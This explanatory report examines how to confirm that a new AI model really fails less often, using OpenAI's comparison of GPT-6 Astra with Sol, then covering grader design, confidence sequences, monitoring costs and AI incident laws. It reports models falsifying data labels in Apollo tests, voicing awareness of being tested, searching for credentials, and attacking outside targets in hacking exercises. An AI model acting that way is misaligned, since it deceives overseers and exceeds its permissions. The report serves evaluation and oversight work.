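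OpenAI's restricted comparison addresses this by leaving out every task on which either model had shown signs of awareness. If those tasks had caused the gap, removing them would have shrunk it. Instead, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the remaining tasks, compared with 53% fewer on the full set.

The comparison can remove only awareness that a model puts into words, so a session in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it would stay in the restricted set. OpenAI considers another result more informative about awareness because the original sessions came from a mix of models. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but only indirect evidence about awareness,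 since comparing two finished sessions is a different task from recognising a test while in the middle of one. OpenAI also found that models reason about grading and monitoring almost equally often in real use and in simulation.

OpenAI had other reasons to believe that Astra had improved. Astra did better than Sol on several tests that OpenAI built after training Astra, and several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, declined in the Codex tasks. Still, awareness of being tested was much more common in some conventional tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. That would be a fall of more than 99%, but across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that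 the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also raise the count. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes noticed real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it believed they were fake, the test overstated the danger. The institute could not yet tell whether that was the reason, and it noted that models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

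The Codex results make it likely that Astra seriously misbehaves less often than Sol on this kind of work, though the reduction may be less than half. OpenAI treats them as an additional signal about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. It also concludes more broadly that Astra is "better aligned". *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects that counts from everyday tasks can't support a general claim about alignment: "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." This is a fair objection to the broad claim, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim about this kind of work. OpenAI can test the narrower claim because it monitors Astra in use. It can check whether serious flags are as rare in real sessions as in the replay, and whether Astra mentions being tested just as often when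 nobody is testing it.

### One failure in place of another

A model may also stop failing in the way the analyst counts and start failing in another way. With Astra, Codex flags became rarer in most categories, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more common. A company that tracked only deception would have reported an improvement and missed this increase. OpenAI had widened its monitoring from 6 categories to 11, which makes it harder for a new kind of misbehaviour to go uncounted.

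A model that invents fewer facts may well decline to answer, give answers too vague to be wrong, or describe real sources incorrectly instead. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Per 1,000 answers to legal questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a court case | 60 | 20 |
| Misdescribes a real case | 30 | 60 |
| Declines, or names no case | 40 | 120 |
| Gives a correct, usable answer | 870 | 800 |

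The company can truthfully announce that invented cases have fallen by two thirds, but the number of misleading answers has fallen only from 90 to 80, and 70 fewer people in every thousand get what they came for. A lawyer may even be worse off, because misdescribed cases are harder to spot than invented ones.

Each answer in this table falls into exactly one row and the rows add up to 1,000, so if the count in one row falls, the count in at least one other row must rise. Analysts who count only one failure mode can't see whether those failures have moved to another category. They can get most of this information by having people sort a few hundred random answers from each period into a full set of categories, including "other".

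OpenAI measures how often its models refuse harmless requests as well as how safely they handle harmful ones. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 did. It also refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer needless caveats, so extra caution doesn't explain the improvement.

When tasks are replayed, OpenAI could check more directly by reading what Astra did on the 73 tasks where the monitor had raised a serious flag for Sol. Astra might have finished the job safely, asked for permission, given up, or caused some other damage that the monitor rated lower. OpenAI would also need to read Sol's responses to the 34 tasks where Astra was flagged. Reading only the first set would make Astra look better than it is, because of regression to the mean.

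### Checks for each rival explanation

| Rival explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| People now bring easier requests | Standardise to the old traffic mix, or give both models the same requests |
| Different people use the new model | Assign users to the models at random, and keep them in their original groups |
| The rate was already falling | Fit the trend before the release and look for a break from it |
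| Something else changed in the same week | Compare with users who stayed on the old model |
| A filter or new instruction did the work | Grade the output before the filter, and run both models with the same instructions |
| The grader misses more failures | Measure recall separately for each model, and calculate how low it would have to be to erase the decline |
| The model hides or no longer mentions the failure | Use a second measure based on what the model did, such as files, purchases or test results |
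| The model behaves better because it suspects a test | Leave out tasks where either model voices suspicion, then compare the result with real use |
| Another failure has replaced the first | Sort a random sample of all outputs into categories that cover every outcome |

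## Setting up monitoring that could confirm a decline

Most of these checks need data from before the repair, which a company can't collect if it starts measuring afterwards. By then it may have deleted the old conversations, and it won't know how much the failure rate used to vary from week to week.

Suppose a company's chatbot invents a citation in 20 of every 100,000 responses, and the company hopes that a new model will do better. To be able to confirm a decline, it should:

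1. Write down what counts as an invented citation, what will grade the responses, which users the claim covers and the smallest decline worth announcing (here, 20%).
2. Grade a random sample of live responses every week, starting at least 12 weeks before the release. For each response, record the model version, standing instructions, filters, reasoning setting and kind of request.
3. Have people label some of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them, and use the labels to measure the grader's errors.
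4. Publish a forecast before the release, along with the result that would refute it.
5. After the release, give the old and new models equal random samples of current requests every week, for as long as the old model can still run.
6. Collect users' reports on a structured form and publish the totals with usage figures for each version.

If the grader changes, the company has to regrade the old samples with the new one. If it has had to delete the old conversations, it can instead run both graders on the same current responses for a few weeks. If the old grader finds 20 failures and the new one finds 25, the company can expect the measured failure rate to jump by about 25% at the changeover. This is less reliable than regrading, because the two graders might differ by a different factor on an older model's responses. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam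 et al., 2026) recommends using a grader from a different model family than the model it grades.

People change their requests as they get used to a new model, so the old model needs to answer current requests as well as those from when it was in use.

The company might forecast that the new model will invent half as many citations as the old one on the same requests, and that the live rate will fall from 20 to between 8 and 14 per 100,000. It could add that it will consider the forecast wrong if the live rate over the first 12 weeks is above 16. An outside registry should hold a dated copy, so that nobody can adjust the forecast later.

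### Reports to find failures, samples to measure them

Drug regulators use reports to find unknown problems. They measure known problems through active surveillance, which means looking for events in a defined population. An AI company needs both methods for the same reason. A grader finds only the failures its instructions describe, while a user can report one that nobody had thought of. Once reports reveal a new failure, the company can define it, add it to the grader's instructions and regrade stored samples to learn how common it was before anyone reported it.

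Reports are useful for this only if they contain enough detail. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports to the FDA about AI-based devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many fields were empty, and much of the remaining information was inaccurate, vague or misleading. A chatbot company can avoid some of these problems by automatically filling in the model version, date and settings on its report form and attaching the conversation if the user agrees. It could also ask whether the user had recently seen news about the failure, which would help identify stimulated reporting. Aggregated individual reporting, the system Dai and colleagues propose, could use the same form.

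The FDA's Sentinel system is the best model for measuring known problems. A 2007 law required the agency to build a way of monitoring drugs through existing medical records. The agency began with Mini-Sentinel, the pilot it used to investigate dabigatran, and launched the full system in 2016.

In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and health systems keep their own patient records rather than sending them to a central database, but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question about a drug, a coordinating centre writes a program that defines the drug, the event, the patients who qualify and the period during which an event counts. Each organisation runs the same program on its own records and normally returns only summary results, which the centre combines. Because the definitions are in the program, the FDA can have it run again a year later and know that it is counting the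 same thing. The FDA can require a manufacturer to conduct a new safety study only after determining that it can't answer the question using Sentinel.

An outside body could write a grading program for AI companies to run on their own logs. Each company would report the number of responses and failures for each model version. The companies would have to agree on a common log format, and the outside body would have to keep the grader's instructions secret between runs so that nobody could train a model to satisfy them. The outside body would also need to check some results by hand, since the companies would be testing their own products. No such system seems to exist for chatbots.

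### Checking the results every week

With weekly samples, the company may be tempted to test for a decline every week and announce one as soon as the result is statistically significant. If the failure rate hasn't changed, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false finding, but repeating the test as data accumulate raises that chance. With evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. About half of these false findings would be apparent declines.

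A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each time the company checks the data, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The company can therefore check as often as it likes and stop at any time.

Each week, the company gives the old and new models separate random samples of current requests, of equal size, and people confirm the failures that the grader flags. Suppose they have confirmed n failures so far, k of them from the new model. If p is the new model's true share of such failures, the chance of exactly this split is the left-hand side below. The confidence sequence keeps every value of p for which:

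[n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) > 0.05 ÷ (n + 1)

Each p that remains corresponds to a ratio of p ÷ (1 − p) between the new failure rate and the old one.

The right-hand side comes from the same kind of bet as Dai and colleagues' test of users' reports. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, weighted equally, each possible k from 0 to n has the same probability, 1 ÷ (n + 1). The formula rules out a value of p once the data are at least 20 times as probable under this average as under that value. If p is the true value, the chance that this will ever happen is at most 1 in 20, which is where the 95% comes from.

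Suppose the new model halves the failure rate, the grader catches 80% of failures by either model, and each model answers 125,000 requests a week. People should then confirm about 20 failures a week by the old model and 10 by the new one. If the counts match these expectations exactly, the intervals for the ratio are:

| Weeks | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
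|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.23 to 1.07 | 0.14 to 1.54 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 0.34 to 0.73 | 0.26 to 0.92 |
| 8 | 160 | 80 | 0.38 to 0.65 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| 12 | 240 | 120 | 0.40 to 0.62 | 0.34 to 0.73 |

The confidence sequence is wider at every look than an ordinary confidence interval because it has to remain valid whenever the company decides to stop. The guarantee assumes that failures are independent and that the true ratio stays constant, so if the company changes the new model's instructions halfway through, it has to start a new sequence.

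Vaccine researchers often use a related method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which raises an alarm when an adverse event becomes more common than expected.

### When to declare a decline, and when to withdraw the claim

The company should choose its rule before the release. A reasonable one would require all of the following:

- The whole confidence sequence for the ratio lies below 0.8, which means a fall of at least 20% on the same kind of requests.
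- At least eight weeks have passed since the release, and the live failure rate was lower in both four-week blocks than in any of the three blocks before the release.
- People have measured the grader's recall separately for each model, and the upper limit stays below 0.8 after correcting for any difference.
- No equally serious failure has become common enough to cancel the improvement.

In the example, the new model meets the first condition in week 8 if the counts match expectations exactly. With normal random variation in the counts, it has about an 80% chance of meeting the condition in week 12. If the true fall is less than 20%, the chance of ever meeting it is at most 5%.

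Meeting the condition on live traffic is much weaker evidence by itself, because if nothing had changed and the five blocks varied at random, the two new ones would still be the lowest one time in ten. But without this condition, the company can say only that the model has improved, not that users encounter fewer invented citations.

A company should need less evidence to withdraw a claim than to make one, because people may act on a false assurance. If the improvement disappeared completely after the announcement, a new confidence sequence would take about 25 weeks to show that the ratio had risen above 0.8. A faster rule is to suspend the claim if the measured ratio over any four-week block exceeds 0.8. This rule would catch a complete relapse in the first full block after it began about 92% of the time. If the new model still had half as many failures as the old one, the chance of a false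 alarm in any block would be under 1%.

The company should also suspend the claim if the live rate returns to its old range, or if someone finds a mistake in the grading or sampling that could explain the decline. When the company replaces the model, the claim no longer applies to the product, and the company needs to run a new comparison for the new model. The notice of a suspension should be as easy to find as the original announcement, and the company can restore the claim only by passing the original test on new data.

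### Statistical monitoring of medical AI

Dolin and colleagues argue that makers of medical AI should test for changes in performance in much this way, with stated error rates and a margin chosen in advance. They consider current monitoring manual, sporadic and reactive. They would first test whether the patients or their diseases have changed, then whether the system has become less accurate by more than the margin, and then which groups of patients are affected. An average can hide worse performance in a single group.

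In their main test, they assume that performance has not fallen by more than the margin until the data show otherwise. They say this is particularly useful for showing sustained performance, but a test with few cases will rarely detect a real fall. To show that a system has remained accurate, the analyst has to assume that it has become worse and look for evidence against that. Under the rule for invented citations, the analyst likewise assumes that the improvement is smaller than 20% until the confidence sequence rules that out.

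On the practical side, Dolin and colleagues worry mainly about a shortage of correct answers to check the system's outputs against. For example, a hospital may not learn for months whether a scan showed cancer. They suggest choosing the most informative cases for experts to label, or using substitutes such as billing codes, which may also become less accurate over time. Their framework covers systems that predict or diagnose, and they leave chatbots to future work.

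They also cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. In the original study, *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. They found that 62 summaries (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A maker could have a plan that the summary doesn't mention, so the share of tools with some plan may be higher. Monitoring is often missing elsewhere too. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used.

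### Cost and privacy

The company in the example grades three samples of 125,000 responses each week, one from live traffic and one from each of the two models in the comparison. If generating and grading a response costs two cents, the total is about $7,500 a week. If the grader wrongly flags one acceptable response in a thousand, people have to read about 415 flagged responses a week, which is nearly a full-time job at five minutes each.

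A large AI company can easily afford that. A small one that could pay for only a tenth of the sample would need about 80 weeks instead of eight to confirm that the failure rate had halved, and would probably have replaced the model by then. It should therefore monitor a more common failure, or sample only from a narrower group of requests in which the failure is more frequent.

Reading conversations also intrudes on users. The company can have an automatic grader do most of the reading inside its own systems, remove personal details from flagged responses before staff read them, and publish only totals. It has to handle responses from both periods the same way, because OpenAI suspected that removing personal details had caused false alarms in its tests of GPT-5.5. Deletion rules may also leave the company with old totals but no conversations to regrade. One solution is to keep conversations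 from users who have agreed to long-term storage. These users may differ from everyone else, so the company should compare their failure rate with the rate in all traffic before anything is deleted.

### What customers and outsiders can do

A business customer can't see other people's conversations, but it can count how often its own staff use a system and check the answers against its own records. A law firm whose chatbot invents a citation in 2% of its answers would need about 2,400 answers from each version to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 1%. Its lawyers should be checking every citation anyway, so the extra work is mostly recording what they find. The result applies only to that firm's kind of work, but that is probably what the firm cares about most.

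For hospitals and clinics, the NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* recommends continuous monitoring and an assessment of every update. It also recommends that staff report concerns to the developer and to the Yellow Card system, Britain's scheme for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, similarly divide the work between developers, who watch for changes in the product's performance, and the organisations that adopt it, which check whether it is safe in their own work. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints are unlikely to be enough for monitoring AI in health, but warn that organisations may find it hard to combine their data.

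Outsiders with no access to logs can run saved prompts on each new version and collect structured reports. These methods can refute a broad claim or give it some support, but they can't establish the live failure rate. To establish that rate, outsiders need the company to run their grader on its logs, or they need a regulator with the power to demand access.

A regulation published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 lets the European Union's AI Office order companies to give access to their AI systems and retain data. The office can also appoint independent experts to help. These powers cover most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. But the office can use them only to enforce the AI Act, and a misleading claim about hallucinations might not violate the Act.

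### What the law requires

None of the main laws on AI incidents explicitly requires companies to report how much people use their systems.

| Law | Duty | Status in December 2026 | Exposure data required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime | Applies in form, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specified |
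| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases | As for Article 72 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the monitoring described here. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers* says companies must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how a high-risk system performs. But Article 72 doesn't require them to calculate or publish a failure rate, which they could hardly calculate without counting exposures.

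Article 73 concerns individual incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a company has up to ten days to report a death and two days to report a widespread infringement, and must investigate the cause. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system, which is the purpose they suit best.

Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so they normally don't cover a general chatbot. The July regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not the articles themselves, so the articles probably have little practical effect yet. Systems already on the market when the classification rules start will mostly be exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template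 for monitoring plans, in which it could ask for usage figures. Article 55 of the Act already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

The two American laws cover much graver events than ordinary errors. SB 53, for example, covers a developer losing control of a model and someone being injured or killed as a result. The reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act.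 The department might be able to use that power to ask for exposure data.

California collects mileage figures from companies that test self-driving cars. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be the number of responses from each model version, broken down by kind of use.
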